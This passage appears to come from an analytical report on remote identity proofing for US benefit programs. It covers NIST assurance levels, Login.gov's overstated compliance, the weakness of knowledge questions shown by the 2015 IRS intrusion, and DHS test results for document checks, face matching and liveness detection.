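1. Describe the service, its groups of users and what each group can do.
2. Estimate the harm if an impostor got in as a member of each group, and rate it low, moderate or high.
3. Choose an initial level. Low impact leads to IAL1, moderate to IAL2 and high to IAL3.
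4. Adjust the level or the individual controls after considering privacy, current threats and the difficulties that honest users may face.
5. Monitor the results and make changes.

The second step leaves a lot to judgment. The General Services Administration's *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2020, updated in June 2025 for the new guidelines) gives federal agencies five categories of harm, including financial loss, unauthorized access to information and danger to human safety. It rates a "limited" financial loss as low, a "serious" one as moderate and a "severe or catastrophic" one as high, but attaches no dollar amounts. NIST recommends that agencies develop their own thresholds and also consider how many people a failure would affect.

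An agency choosing an assurance level for unemployment insurance would underestimate the risk if it considered only the loss from one false claim. A single claim filed under a stolen identity may cost a state little relative to its budget, though it can seriously harm the worker if the state then blocks their own claim. During the pandemic, criminals filed so many of these claims that the combined loss was enormous.

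NIST also describes typical users at each level. IAL1 suits services whose users cannot commit fraud directly through the website and are not paid until staff complete a manual or offline process. IAL2 suits services whose users can change financial information, such as the bank account for direct deposit. A state website where Baca can file a claim and choose where the money goes fits the IAL2 description. If she could only look up the status of her claim, a lower level might be enough. NIST suggests splitting services this way so that people can use the less sensitive functions with fewer checks.

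The IAL3 description fits system administrators and people with access to large sets of sensitive records, not ordinary benefit claimants. Requiring every claimant to attend an on-site session would also be a heavy burden. Agencies that pay benefits online are therefore likely to choose IAL2, although it is meant to protect only against basic falsification.

In the fourth step, an agency can add controls against a specific threat without raising the level, replace a required control with an alternative, or lower the level. NIST requires the agency to consider whether legitimate users might fail or abandon the identity check, and to record its decisions in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement. Providers that depart from the standard must tell their customers. Two agencies can follow NIST's process and still end up with different checks for similar benefits.

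### Who has to follow the guidelines

In May 2019, the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to implement NIST's identity guidelines and any later versions, according to GAO. NIST also presents its 2017 guidelines as requirements for federal agencies.

NIST says only that state, local and tribal governments "may consider the use of these standards where appropriate". States run unemployment insurance, and federal funding alone doesn't make the guidelines binding on their labor departments. The guidelines did not require the seven labor agencies that still used knowledge questions in 2024 to stop using them.

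A state can still take on the requirements by adopting them in its own laws or policies, or by writing IAL2 into a contract with a private company such as ID.me. The federal government could also make a certain level of proofing a condition of taking part in a program. States that join the Labor Department's arrangement with Login.gov use a federal service, but they should find out which level it provides for their claimants.

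### Login.gov's claimed compliance

Login.gov's history shows why a state should ask whether a service meets the level it claims. GSA launched Login.gov in 2017, and in 2019 the agency's chief information officer stated that it could support IAL1 or IAL2. The 2017 rules for IAL2 required comparing applicants with the photos on their identity documents. Login.gov did not do this, so it could check a license without establishing that the applicant was the person pictured on it.

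The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov’s Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* made the problem public in March 2023. It found that GSA had failed to tell the agencies using Login.gov about known noncompliance. GAO later reported that officials responsible for Login.gov learned in 2020 that IAL2 services were not available but did not notify customer agencies until February 2022. Login.gov kept billing after that notice, and by May 2022 it had charged its IAL2 customers more than $10 million.

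GSA accepted that the claims were wrong. Sonny Hashmi, who headed the GSA division responsible for Login.gov, told MeriTalk that they were "completely unacceptable" and that GSA had referred the matter to the inspector general as soon as it uncovered them in early 2022. The inspector general also says the inquiry began when GSA's lawyers notified the office. Hashmi's account does not explain why Login.gov officials had let the claims stand since 2020.

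Login.gov may have had good reasons not to compare faces. An analysis by BTW Media treats fairness, privacy and alternatives to automated face matching as legitimate concerns for a public service, but faults Login.gov for not changing its claims, contracts and bills to match when it decided against a required control. That seems right, because agencies that knew the comparison was missing could have added their own check or accepted the risk, but they had no reason to do either while they believed they had IAL2.

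The 2017 scale may also have made the shortfall harder to describe. Login.gov collected images of licenses and checked personal details, which was more than IAL1 then required but did not meet IAL2, and there was no level in between. The current IAL1 better describes such a service.

After the inspector general's report, GSA corrected its website and documents to show that Login.gov offered only IAL1. TIGTA (2024), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that in June 2023 the Internal Revenue Service was using Login.gov for two applications that needed only IAL1. GSA completed a pilot of in-person proofing at post offices in March 2024 and began another for remote proofing. As of July 2024, no independent auditor had certified the service at IAL2. Of the 24 large federal agencies that GAO surveyed, 21 used Login.gov for identity proofing and 12 said its lack of alignment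 with NIST's guidelines was a challenge.

GSA announced in October 2024 that Login.gov had obtained independent certification at IAL2. That certification reflects NIST's 2017 guidelines, which did not include the current rules on forged media. When NIST presented the current guidelines in August 2025, it was still preparing the criteria for assessing whether providers conform to them.

Under the current guidelines, providers must give agencies the written procedures they follow at each level. This requirement would have helped Login.gov's customers only if the procedures had been accurate and someone had compared them with the requirements. A state that relies on an IAL2 result can ask for the provider's certificate, check which version of the guidelines it covers, and request the record of how the provider verified each claimant. The state has to ask separately how often the provider misses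 forged media, since an IAL2 certificate doesn't imply any particular rate.

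## Knowledge questions and personal-data checks

A provider can check an applicant without images by comparing the details the applicant types with official records, or by asking questions about the applicant's past. Deepfakes do not help a thief pass either check on a website, because neither uses a camera. But both checks depend on information that other people can learn, and criminals had collected a great deal of it before image generators became common.

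### Matching details against records

When Teresa Baca types her name, birth date and Social Security number, the provider checks them against the Social Security Administration's records or another authoritative or credible source. For a driver's license, Temoshok and colleagues give the example of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' verification service, which provides access to state license data. Federal law requires people to supply a Social Security number to collect unemployment insurance, so the state has a number to check.

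Matching an applicant's details against the record works well against careless inventions. If a fraudster makes up a number, or pairs a real one with the wrong birth date, the details should not agree.

A match proves that a Teresa Baca with that birth date and number exists and that the applicant knows those details, but not that the applicant is Baca. A thief who has bought her details will therefore pass, just as a thief with her stolen license would pass validation. Better records would not prevent this, because nothing in the request shows who typed it.

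Stolen records often contain mistakes, and a data check can help a thief correct them if its error message identifies which detail is wrong. NIST notes that people often call this "data washing". NIST requires providers to keep unsuccessful applicants from working out which details were right, but lets providers choose how. As a result, an honest applicant who mistypes a birth date may get only a vague refusal.

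### How the questions work

Knowledge-based verification tries to confirm identity by asking for something a thief should not know. *ID Verification*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), describes questions based on credit history and public records. People also call these "out-of-wallet" questions, because a stolen wallet should not contain the answers.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance website HealthCare.gov, has offered such a service to state Medicaid and children's health insurance agencies. According to undated CMS guidance, the state agency submits the applicant's basic details, and the service checks them and may return questions. After the applicant answers, the service reports whether identity proofing is complete. *Verifying your Identity in the Marketplace* (2025), a CMS leaflet for HealthCare.gov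 applicants, lists possible topics, including past addresses, cars, former employers, the lender on a credit card, and the amount of a mortgage. Applicants pick each answer from a list and have to get enough of them right.

These questions differ from the "security questions" that people set up in advance for logging in, such as a grandmother's maiden name. NIST stopped accepting those for login in 2017. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) quotes NIST's explanation that attackers could easily discover many of the answers and that some questions had few possible answers.

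Multiple-choice questions make it easier for a thief who knows only some of the answers to pass. Suppose a provider asks four questions with five options each and requires three correct answers. Someone guessing at random would pass about 3% of the time. A thief who knows two of the answers needs to guess only one of the other two correctly, and would pass 36% of the time. A thief who knows three would always pass.

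### The 2015 intrusion at the Internal Revenue Service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used both checks on Get Transcript, a website where taxpayers could view and download their tax records. According to TIGTA's *Improved Tax Return Filing and Tax Account Access Authentication Processes and Procedures Are Needed* (2015), new users confirmed an email address, then entered a taxpayer number, birth date, filing status and address. If these matched the IRS's records, users answered questions that an outside company had drawn from credit reports and other data.

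In 2015, intruders went through these steps using personal details stolen elsewhere. The IRS traced 224,688 attempts to suspicious email domains. The table shows the outcomes of these attempts, using figures from TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals Potentially...* (2016).

| Check | Attempts | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match of personal details with IRS records | 224,688 | 151,943 | 72,745 | 68% |
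| Knowledge questions | 151,943 | 124,870 | 27,073 | 82% |

The personal-data match stopped more than twice as many attempts as the knowledge questions did. The match came first, so it probably removed the intruders with the poorest data and left better-informed ones to face the questions. System errors also caused some of the failures. Still, the IRS added the questions to stop people who already had a taxpayer's basic details, and 82% of the attempts that reached the questions succeeded.

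Beyond the 224,688 attempts, TIGTA's auditors found signs of successful access to another 355,262 accounts that the IRS had not identified. The IRS later estimated that intruders might have reached 724,000 accounts, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen IRS's Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016).

The correct answers did not alert IRS staff. John Koskinen, then the IRS commissioner, said at a hearing published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Internal Revenue Service Data Theft Affecting Taxpayer Information* (2016) that the attempts began in mid-February but staff did not notice them until mid-May, partly because taxpayers had successfully downloaded 23 million transcripts that filing season. Staff first noticed a backlog of undeliverable confirmation emails, which they initially mistook for an attempt to overload the site.

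The transcripts gave the intruders better information than they had started with. A transcript could include the Social Security numbers of a taxpayer's children or former spouse, and income details that would make a false tax return more convincing. Koskinen told the committee that the IRS had paid $39 million in refunds on about 13,000 possibly fraudulent returns, though the real taxpayers might have filed some of them.

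### How often honest people fail

Koskinen also told the senators that over 20% of people who tried to download a transcript could not answer the questions about themselves. That means fewer than 80% passed, compared with 82% of the intruders' attempts. The comparison is rough because the IRS may have counted the two groups differently and some of the people who failed were impostors.

Knowledge questions are useful only if honest applicants pass them more often than thieves do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are thieves. If 82% of the thieves and 80% of the honest applicants pass, the provider accepts 82 thieves and 720 honest people. Thieves still make up about 10% of those who pass, the same share as before the questions, and the provider has turned away 180 honest people.

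Pindrop, which develops voice recognition for call centers, reported a worse result in 2022. At one national call center, 92% of fraudsters passed the questions but only 46% of genuine customers did, according to Biometric Update's *KBA twice as helpful to bad actors as customers*. At those rates, thieves in the example above would make up 10% of applicants but 18% of those who passed, so passing would be a reason for suspicion.

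Pindrop sells an alternative to the questions, and the 92% comes from only one of its three case studies. Security Magazine reported that fraudsters passed the questions more than 25% of the time across all the institutions Pindrop studied. The study covered telephone calls to financial institutions, where callers face different conditions from people filling in a benefit form. The 92% is not a typical rate, but the study supports the IRS evidence that the questions can fail badly.

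Genuine applicants may forget when they opened an account or not recognize a lender's name, and those who have never borrowed money cannot be asked about a loan. A 2015 article in Biometric Update cited research from Gartner, a consultancy, that put average US failure rates at 10% to 15%. The rate could reach 30% in some groups, including people with little public data about them.

### Data breaches and the slow retreat

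The IRS intruders could get the identities elsewhere. Koskinen said breaches across the economy had put an "unimaginable amount of personal data" in criminals' hands. He called the questions a perfectly good mechanism, which private financial institutions had also used, but said events were overtaking them.

In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach affecting 147 million people. It exposed names, Social Security numbers and addresses, the details that a personal-data match compares. Past addresses are also a common topic for knowledge questions. The breach was especially awkward because agencies relied on credit bureaus to supply those questions. People cannot change their birth date or past addresses after a breach, as they can a password.

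NIST issued guidance the same year that effectively prohibited knowledge-based verification for sensitive services. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) examined how six federal agencies had responded. The IRS and the General Services Administration had stopped using the questions for Get Transcript and Login.gov. The Department of Veterans Affairs still used them for some people. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to use them less or stop but had no specific plans, and CMS did not intend to stop.

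Several officials cited the cost of the alternatives and the difficulty of serving everyone with them. Some applicants, for instance, have no mobile phone that could confirm their identity. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that the alternatives were not feasible for the people it served. GAO disagreed and pointed to the variety of methods available.

The officials had a point about access, since people can answer questions without a smartphone or camera. But the questions also exclude people, especially those with thin credit files, and that is harder to accept because the questions don't stop thieves.

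GAO has since marked all its recommendations as implemented, but several agencies met them only by writing a plan. The Postal Service replaced the knowledge questions for Informed Delivery, its service for previewing incoming mail. In October 2023, six years after NIST's guidance, CMS submitted a plan to move toward ending its use of such questions.

### What the current standard allows

The 2025 guidelines forbid knowledge-based verification at the verification step but allow providers to include it in a fraud management program. A provider may therefore consider the answers alongside other signals, such as a phone number recently moved to a new device.

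Knowledge questions are useful as an extra fraud signal only if thieves and honest applicants answer them differently. In the IRS case, intruders failed the questions in 18% of their attempts, while more than 20% of users overall failed them, so the answers would not have helped identify fraud. NIST requires providers to monitor how well their fraud checks work and to give applicants a way to resolve problems with them. A provider that still asks the questions should therefore measure its own pass rates for thieves and honest applicants, and drop the questions if the rates are similar.

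### What generative AI adds

Generative AI can help an attacker use stolen data to impersonate someone more quickly. Software can search leaked files and public records for one person's details, reconcile conflicting entries and answer questions within a time limit. It may also make better guesses from partial information, such as a likely mortgage amount for a given neighborhood. The attacker can repeat this for many victims with little extra work.

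Generative AI cannot supply a fact that is not in the available data and cannot be inferred from it. The IRS intruders also had little room to improve. They already passed the questions 82% of the time, so perfect answers would have raised their success at that step by only about a fifth. They also made roughly 2,500 attempts a day, if the 224,688 attempts were spread evenly over three months.

The larger risk is that impersonation will take so little effort that fraudsters can target more people and smaller payments. Harder questions would do little to prevent this and would probably cause more honest applicants to fail. Some of the fraud checks that NIST recommends are a better response because they do not depend on whether the applicant knows the victim's details. These include looking for many applications from one device or an unusual rate of attempts.

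### Who still asks

Rhode Island's labor agency was one of the seven that used knowledge questions in 2024, and the Digital Benefits Network found that its questions came from the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The 2023 edition of the network's survey, on the Digital Government Hub, had linked the company's questions to Iowa, Kansas, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. By 2024 Wisconsin was using Login.gov. These counts come from public information, and the 2023 researchers thought the true number was probably higher than four. More states have since joined the Labor Department's arrangement with Login.gov, so fewer may now rely on the questions.

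The clearest recent example is HealthCare.gov, the federal site where people in many states apply for subsidized health insurance. In September 2025, two months after NIST published its current guidelines, a CMS leaflet still told applicants to expect questions based on their credit reports.

CMS has since tightened the rules for applications that insurance agents and brokers submit through other websites. About 76% of the plans people actively selected for 2026 involved an agent, a broker or an online insurance seller. Some agents and brokers have enrolled people without their knowledge or switched their plans without permission. A dishonest broker may already have a client's personal details, so matching those details offers little protection.

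CMS's *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026) gave these websites until October 12, 2026 to require identity proofing for higher-risk applications, including those from new customers. The websites can use an IAL2 provider or a "Risk Based Alternative" from the credit bureau Experian. According to HealthSherpa, an enrollment website, Experian's check considers personal details and signals from the applicant's device. The customer must also authorize the broker, for example with a one-time code, and CMS forbids brokers from entering their own phone number or email address in place of the customer's.

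In that document, CMS did not announce an end to credit questions for people who apply on HealthCare.gov themselves. Under the 2025 instructions, applicants who could not answer the questions might have to call Experian's help desk or send CMS copies of documents, such as a driver's license or birth certificate. Uploading the copies was the fastest way to send them.

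## Checks on photographed identity documents

A photograph of a driver's license should be better evidence than typed details, because a thief can know a victim's birth date and address without having the license. But the provider has to judge the card from images alone.

The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry test standard, defines the main ways an image can mislead the provider. A counterfeit is a copy made by someone other than the issuing authority. Tampering is a physical or digital change to a genuine document that makes it materially different from what the authority issued. Document liveness means that the original physical document is present. If someone photographed Teresa Baca's real license on a computer screen, every detail would be correct, but the image should still fail a test of document liveness.

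### From photograph to decision

The applicant first photographs the front of the license. Software then identifies the card's design, because each state has its own and cards with older designs stay in circulation until they expire. If the software picks the wrong design, it will check a genuine card against the wrong template.

Once the software has a template, it can read the card and measure it. *Remote ID validation*, a product page from the vendor IDScan.net, describes character recognition that turns the printed details into text and a template check that looks for inconsistencies in spacing and sizes. Some products also look for security features, such as fine background patterns, tiny lettering and holograms, as far as the photograph shows them.

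The applicant next photographs the back, where a barcode repeats the printed details. The software compares the two sets of data and checks that the barcode follows the expected format. This catches a forger who alters only one side. A match shows only that the two sides are consistent, because an ordinary barcode has no cryptographic signature to prove who created it.

Checks for tampering rely mostly on differences within a single image. Lettering in one field may not match the rest, or the background may change abruptly around the portrait. Photographing a screen can leave moiré, a wavy interference pattern. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of 53 studies, describes how detectors moved from fixed rules about fonts and layout to neural networks trained on examples, as each change in forgers' methods prompted a change in the detectors.

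Finally, the provider can compare the details with the issuer's records. It then combines the results into a decision, often by setting a minimum score. Products differ in how many of these tests they run. NIST guidance on the previous edition of the US standard described suitable products as able to perform "one or more" of its authenticity tests, so two products sold for the same purpose may check different things.

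### What a photograph leaves out

Many of a license's security features can be checked only with the card in hand. Some inks glow under ultraviolet light, some other features appear only in infrared, and raised lettering can be felt. A hologram changes as the card tilts, but a still photograph records it from one angle. Before the first government test of these products, Arun Vemury, director of the Biometric and Identity Technology Center at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), questioned whether an ordinary photo was enough. "Is there enough information there to really actually tell that it's real?" he asked, as Federal News Network reported.

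The table, based on the survey by Das and colleagues, shows how much depends on the method of examination.

| Method | What it preserves | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the card under special lighting | Ultraviolet inks, raised features, the card's material | Needs an examiner, and examiners vary |
| Flatbed scan | Tiny printing and fine patterns | Needs a scanner |
| Phone photograph | Traces of the camera sensor, and moiré from a photographed screen | Blur, distortion, poor light and compression damage fine detail |
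| Phone video | Movement and depth, which also help to detect injection | Compression alters the frames |
| Reading a chip | Data that software can check cryptographically | Needs a document with a chip and a device that can read it |

A phone photograph gives the provider only the license's layout, color, text and any fine detail the camera captured. These are also the easiest parts of a license to imitate in an image.

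### The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally

DHS has run the most informative public test of document-checking products. Its first attempt involved 12 participants and more than 1,000 fraudulent documents. DHS withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*, but Vemury called them "quite large". Accuracy depended on the type of document, the issuing state and the phone that took the picture.

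DHS was more open about the second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which it held at the Maryland Test Facility. Testing ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar notice from Microblink, one of the participants. Seven document-checking systems took part, identified by number instead of name.

DHS measured how often a system accepted a fraudulent document, how often it rejected a genuine one, and how often it failed to process the images. For each measure it set a threshold and a more demanding goal. Microblink (2026) puts the threshold at 10% for all three. The published scores place the goal for false rejections between 0.6%, which met it, and 3.15%, which did not. They place the goal for false acceptances between 0.88% and about 5.7%.

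Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five of the seven systems missed the threshold for false acceptances and four missed the one for false rejections. *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, also from Biometric Update, gives the exact figures for the two best systems.

| System | Fraudulent documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Processing failures |
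|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 0.88% | 3.15% | 0% |
| 5 (Incode) | 13.79% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 3 | Just under 5.7% | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |
| 4 | Above 10% | Above 97% | Within the threshold |
| The other three | All above the threshold | One within the threshold, two above | Within the threshold |

System 6 was the only one to meet the thresholds for both false acceptances and false rejections. System 5 rejected fewer genuine documents but accepted about 16 times as many fakes. If 900 honest applicants and 100 forgers used each system, System 6 would accept about one forger and refuse 28 honest people, while System 5 would accept about 14 forgers and refuse five honest people.

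System 4 had the worst result for honest users. It rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it was over three times as likely to accept a fake as a real license. Microblink, which profits from its rivals' poor results, claims that nearly half of the systems (which would mean three of the seven) did no better than chance. The figures for System 4 do fit that description.

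The test may overstate false rejections. Microblink's account suggests that the systems judged photographs the testers had already taken, whereas in real use a vendor's app may tell the applicant to move out of the glare and try again.

The rally's 10% thresholds match NIST's limits for accepting forged documents and rejecting genuine ones. Only System 6 would have stayed within both on the rally's documents, but the other products could still meet the standard. NIST does not require independent testing of document checks, so a product could meet the limits in its vendor's own test and exceed them in the government's. DHS did not publish vendors' names, so an agency that wants to know how its product performed in the rally would need to ask its provider for the vendor's rally number, if it has one.

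Document checks also add to the refusals from other checks. DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document validation, face recognition and liveness detection. According to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026), the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services, so it has a reason to stress poor results. The 46% figure is still plausible, because if three independent checks each accept 77% of genuine applicants, about 46% would pass all three.

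### Which documents the rally used

Accounts of the rally disagree about where its genuine documents came from. Biometric Update reported that they came from Maryland and California. Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, and gives the total as 24 states in its webinar notice, which matches if DC counts as a state. The likely explanation is that the volunteers were in Maryland and California but several states had issued their documents, as Incode (2026) reports in its account of the rally's face-matching track.

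Incode's posts also conflict on what the document track tested. The later post says the track included deepfakes, synthetic documents and injection attacks, but the earlier one describes it as a test of document authenticity and puts spoofing in a separate track. The later post says Incode's software caught fraudulent documents at the rates the goals required. This is wrong, since Incode's 13.79% missed even the threshold.

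The other accounts also indicate that the test used physical fakes. The fraudulent documents were obtained in collaboration with the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, the criminal investigations arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to ICE's *Forty Years of Forensically Speaking*, the laboratory keeps a library of more than 332,000 genuine, counterfeit and altered documents and reference materials. Singal (2026), in *Inside DHS’s RIVR*, describes a test built on genuine and counterfeit IDs and smartphone images. Microblink adds that the testers validated the material with government equipment that examines documents under several kinds of light, which would make sense only for physical cards.

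The rally therefore measures how well software recognizes the kinds of fakes that an investigative laboratory holds. It doesn't cover AI-generated images, which DHS plans to include in a later round (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Error rates for generated images could be higher or lower, because detectors may or may not have learned to recognize their flaws, which differ from the printing and material flaws of physical counterfeits.

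### How convincing generated documents are

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) argues that people may overestimate the threat. Vinogradov tested publicly available image models on four tasks: creating a whole document from a description, placing a clean document image in an everyday scene, replacing a portrait, and adding text.

The documents created from a description were poor. Many contained nonsense lettering or looked too clean to be real, and several models put pictures of bears on California licenses, presumably because a bear appears on the state flag. Models did better when editing an existing document image, but they damaged parts they should have left alone. They smoothed away background patterns, distorted tiny lettering and sometimes changed the texture of the whole card when asked to change only the portrait.

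According to Vinogradov, a real card gets its fine texture from its materials and from processes such as offset printing and laser engraving, while the models imitate only its general appearance. Document examiners can therefore check the texture even when a fake's layout and colors are right.

The study reports an expert's judgment and no error rates. Vinogradov inspected a set of illustrative images by eye and did not submit them to commercial document checks. The models were general-purpose, with no special training on documents, so the results are better evidence about casual users than about organized criminals who can invest in better tools.

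Vinogradov also points out that blur, compression, low resolution and bad lighting hide the details that separate a genuine card from a generated one. The argument may therefore offer little reassurance to a benefit agency, because someone applying from home controls the camera and the light. A provider can insist on sharp images, but it will then turn away some honest claimants with old phones. It can also ask for a short video of the applicant tilting the card, which Singapore's financial regulator suggests as a way to check holograms. The video gives the software more to examine but makes the task harder for the applicant.

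Das and colleagues report that in 2024 the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, warned that criminals were using generative AI to fabricate or alter identity documents for bank and loan fraud. They also cite the operator of an underground site, who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. Vinogradov doubts the "AI-generated" label and suggests, based on public samples, that the site relied mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, with generative AI in a supporting role.

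If Vinogradov is right, those sales show little about what image generators can do. But an agency faces much the same problem either way, because customers with no forgery skills could buy a plausible image. A forgery that would fail a laboratory examination may still pass an automated check of a phone photograph, and Vinogradov accepts that manipulated documents have passed real identity checks.

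### Detectors and unfamiliar forgeries

A detector learns from the forgeries in its training data, so its usefulness depends on how well it detects new kinds. To test this, Das and colleagues used generative editing to make 140 ID cards modeled on European and Indian documents, then printed the cards and photographed them with four devices. This produced 560 images of forgeries to compare with 136 images of genuine documents.

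The study tested nine publicly available models. Four were general-purpose AI models, which received a fixed prompt asking whether the document was authentic and how confident the model was. The other five were specialized detectors that researchers had trained or adapted on other sets of ID images. The table shows five of the nine. Its last two columns show what happens to genuine documents if the operator makes each model strict enough to miss only 10% or 1% of forgeries.

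| Model | Forgeries missed at the default setting | Genuine documents refused at the default setting | Genuine documents refused if it may miss 10% of forgeries | Genuine documents refused if it may miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 26% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 97% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 28% | 32% | 49% | 79% |
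| EdgeDoc | 31% | 76% | 97% | 98% |

At their default settings, the nine models missed between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. None could meet both of NIST's 10% limits on this test. GPT-5 came closest, but to miss no more than 10% of the forgeries, it would have had to refuse about a quarter of the genuine documents.

A single error rate can mislead a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 3% of genuine documents at its default setting, but it also rated many of the forgeries as very likely genuine. Any setting strict enough to catch most of the forgeries therefore rejected nearly every genuine document too.

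The test was small, and four photographs of the same card are not independent evidence. Das and colleagues present it as a stress test, not a measure of how products perform in service. It included no commercial document-checking product and, apparently, no US driver's license. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were released in 2025, and newer models may do better.

Poor training data probably explains some of the failures. Privacy rules make it hard for researchers to collect real IDs. Only one of the nine public collections that the survey examined contains images from real identity documents, and it consists of small patches, not whole cards, from 30 people in Spain. The rest use mock-ups or synthetic designs without the security features of real cards, and no collection covers physical fakes, digital edits and fully generated documents together. A detector trained on mock-ups may learn features that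 only mock-ups have. EdgeDoc's training data included cards altered with AI, and it still rejected three-quarters of the genuine documents.

Companies can train on larger private collections, and in international competitions, models trained on such data clearly beat those trained on public data. Commercial products may therefore do better than the nine public models, though in the rally five of seven commercial systems could not keep false acceptances to 10% even with physical fakes. Microblink advertises "100 percent deepfake detection in DHS-powered testing", but does not explain in its announcement what the test involved or whether the deepfakes were documents or faces.

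### What the issuer can confirm

Looking up the license with its issuer avoids having to judge an image. If a forger invented the license number, the state should have no matching record, however good the image is.

A copied license passes a record lookup because its details are true, and stolen details pass any record match for the same reason. A search of New Mexico's records would return the same result whether a thief had stolen Teresa Baca's card, obtained a picture of it or bought a forgery with her details on it. Lookups therefore give criminals more reason to use real people's details instead of inventing them.

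A lookup that compares only text also doesn't check the portrait. If a forger has replaced Baca's portrait with the thief's, the state will confirm her details and the face-matching software will correctly report that the selfie matches the card. Only inspecting the image could then reveal the fraud.

NIST allows providers to compare the applicant's face with the issuer's records instead of the photograph on the card. The software would compare the thief's selfie with the state's photo of Baca, so a new portrait on the card would make no difference. This would work only where a state lets the provider check faces against its photo files.

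## Face matching and liveness detection

The provider runs two separate checks on Teresa Baca's selfie, and an impostor can pass one but fail the other. Face matching estimates how closely the selfie resembles the portrait on her license. Liveness detection estimates whether the camera recorded a living person or a copy of one.

| What the camera records | Does the face match the license? | Is a live person there? |
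|---|---|---|
| Baca, with her own license | Yes | Yes |
| A thief's face, with Baca's license | No | Yes |
| A photo or video of Baca, with Baca's license | Yes | No |
| A thief's face, with a forged license that carries the thief's portrait | Yes | Yes |

Only liveness detection can catch the impostor in the third row. The one in the fourth row passes both checks.

### Match scores and thresholds

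Matching software finds the face in each image and crops it. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. The software compares the lists and gives a similarity score, and the provider accepts the match if the score is above a chosen threshold.

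Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70. Baca's selfie scores 82 against her license photo, and her sister's selfie scores 61 against the same photo. Ten years later the portrait on file is old and Baca scores only 68, so the software rejects her. Lowering the threshold to 60 would make the software accept Baca, but it would also accept her sister.

Each vendor scores face matches on its own scale, so a score of 82 does not mean there is an 82% chance that two photos show the same person. The scores mean little until someone tests them on known pairs of photos. A developer can compare many pairs of photos of different people and find the score that only one pair in 10,000 exceeds, which is NIST's limit for false matches. The developer then counts how many pairs of photos of the same person fall below that score.

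### Matching in the 2025 rally

The Remote Identity Validation Rally, the DHS test in which most document checks did badly, also had a track for matching selfies to identity documents. The testers used 1,632 volunteers and three phones (an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22), according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

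Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that 10 of 16 systems met all of the rally's thresholds and five met its stricter goals. Three of the others refused more than half of the genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist at SAIC who presented the results, suggested that the cause might be the systems' configuration or trouble processing the images. The selfies caused little difficulty, but some systems had trouble finding and cropping the small portrait on the photographed document.

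The best systems rarely confused two random people. Paravision, a face recognition company, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000. But random pairs are easy to tell apart, because many of them differ in age, sex or skin color. When the testers compared people from similar demographic groups, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate on this harder comparison. Ten systems met all the thresholds, so the thresholds evidently did not cover it.

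False match rates for people of the same sex and similar age are a better guide to fraud than rates for random pairs, because a thief with many stolen identities can choose one belonging to someone similar. A system that only just meets NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 random pairs would make about one in 900 comparisons between similar people, if its rate rose by the same factor as the median system's. Shufti, another vendor that met the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. Paravision was the only vendor to stay below one in 10,000.

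Even with a false match rate of one in 900, an impostor who relies on a chance resemblance will usually fail. Good matching software therefore gives a thief more reason to copy the victim's face, and the provider has to rely on liveness detection to identify the copy.

### Passive and active liveness detection

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two techniques. One, passive liveness detection, judges an image or video that the phone has already taken. The applicant takes an ordinary selfie, and the software looks for signs of a copy, such as the flatness of a print or the pattern of a screen.

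In active liveness detection, the app may prompt the applicant to blink or turn their head, and the software checks in real time that the face responds as a real one would. Some products instead show a sequence of colors on the phone's screen and check whether the colors reflect from the face as they would from skin on a three-dimensional head.

The active method gives the software more evidence, because a still photo cannot show the head turning on request. However, the applicant has to understand the instruction and be able to carry it out. A passive check is quicker and needs no instructions, but the software has only one capture to analyze.

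Both methods compare a score with a threshold, so they involve the same trade-off as matching, here between accepting spoofs and refusing living people. The technical literature calls the share of spoofs accepted the "attack presentation classification error rate" and the share of living people refused the "bona fide presentation classification error rate".

### Liveness detection in the rally

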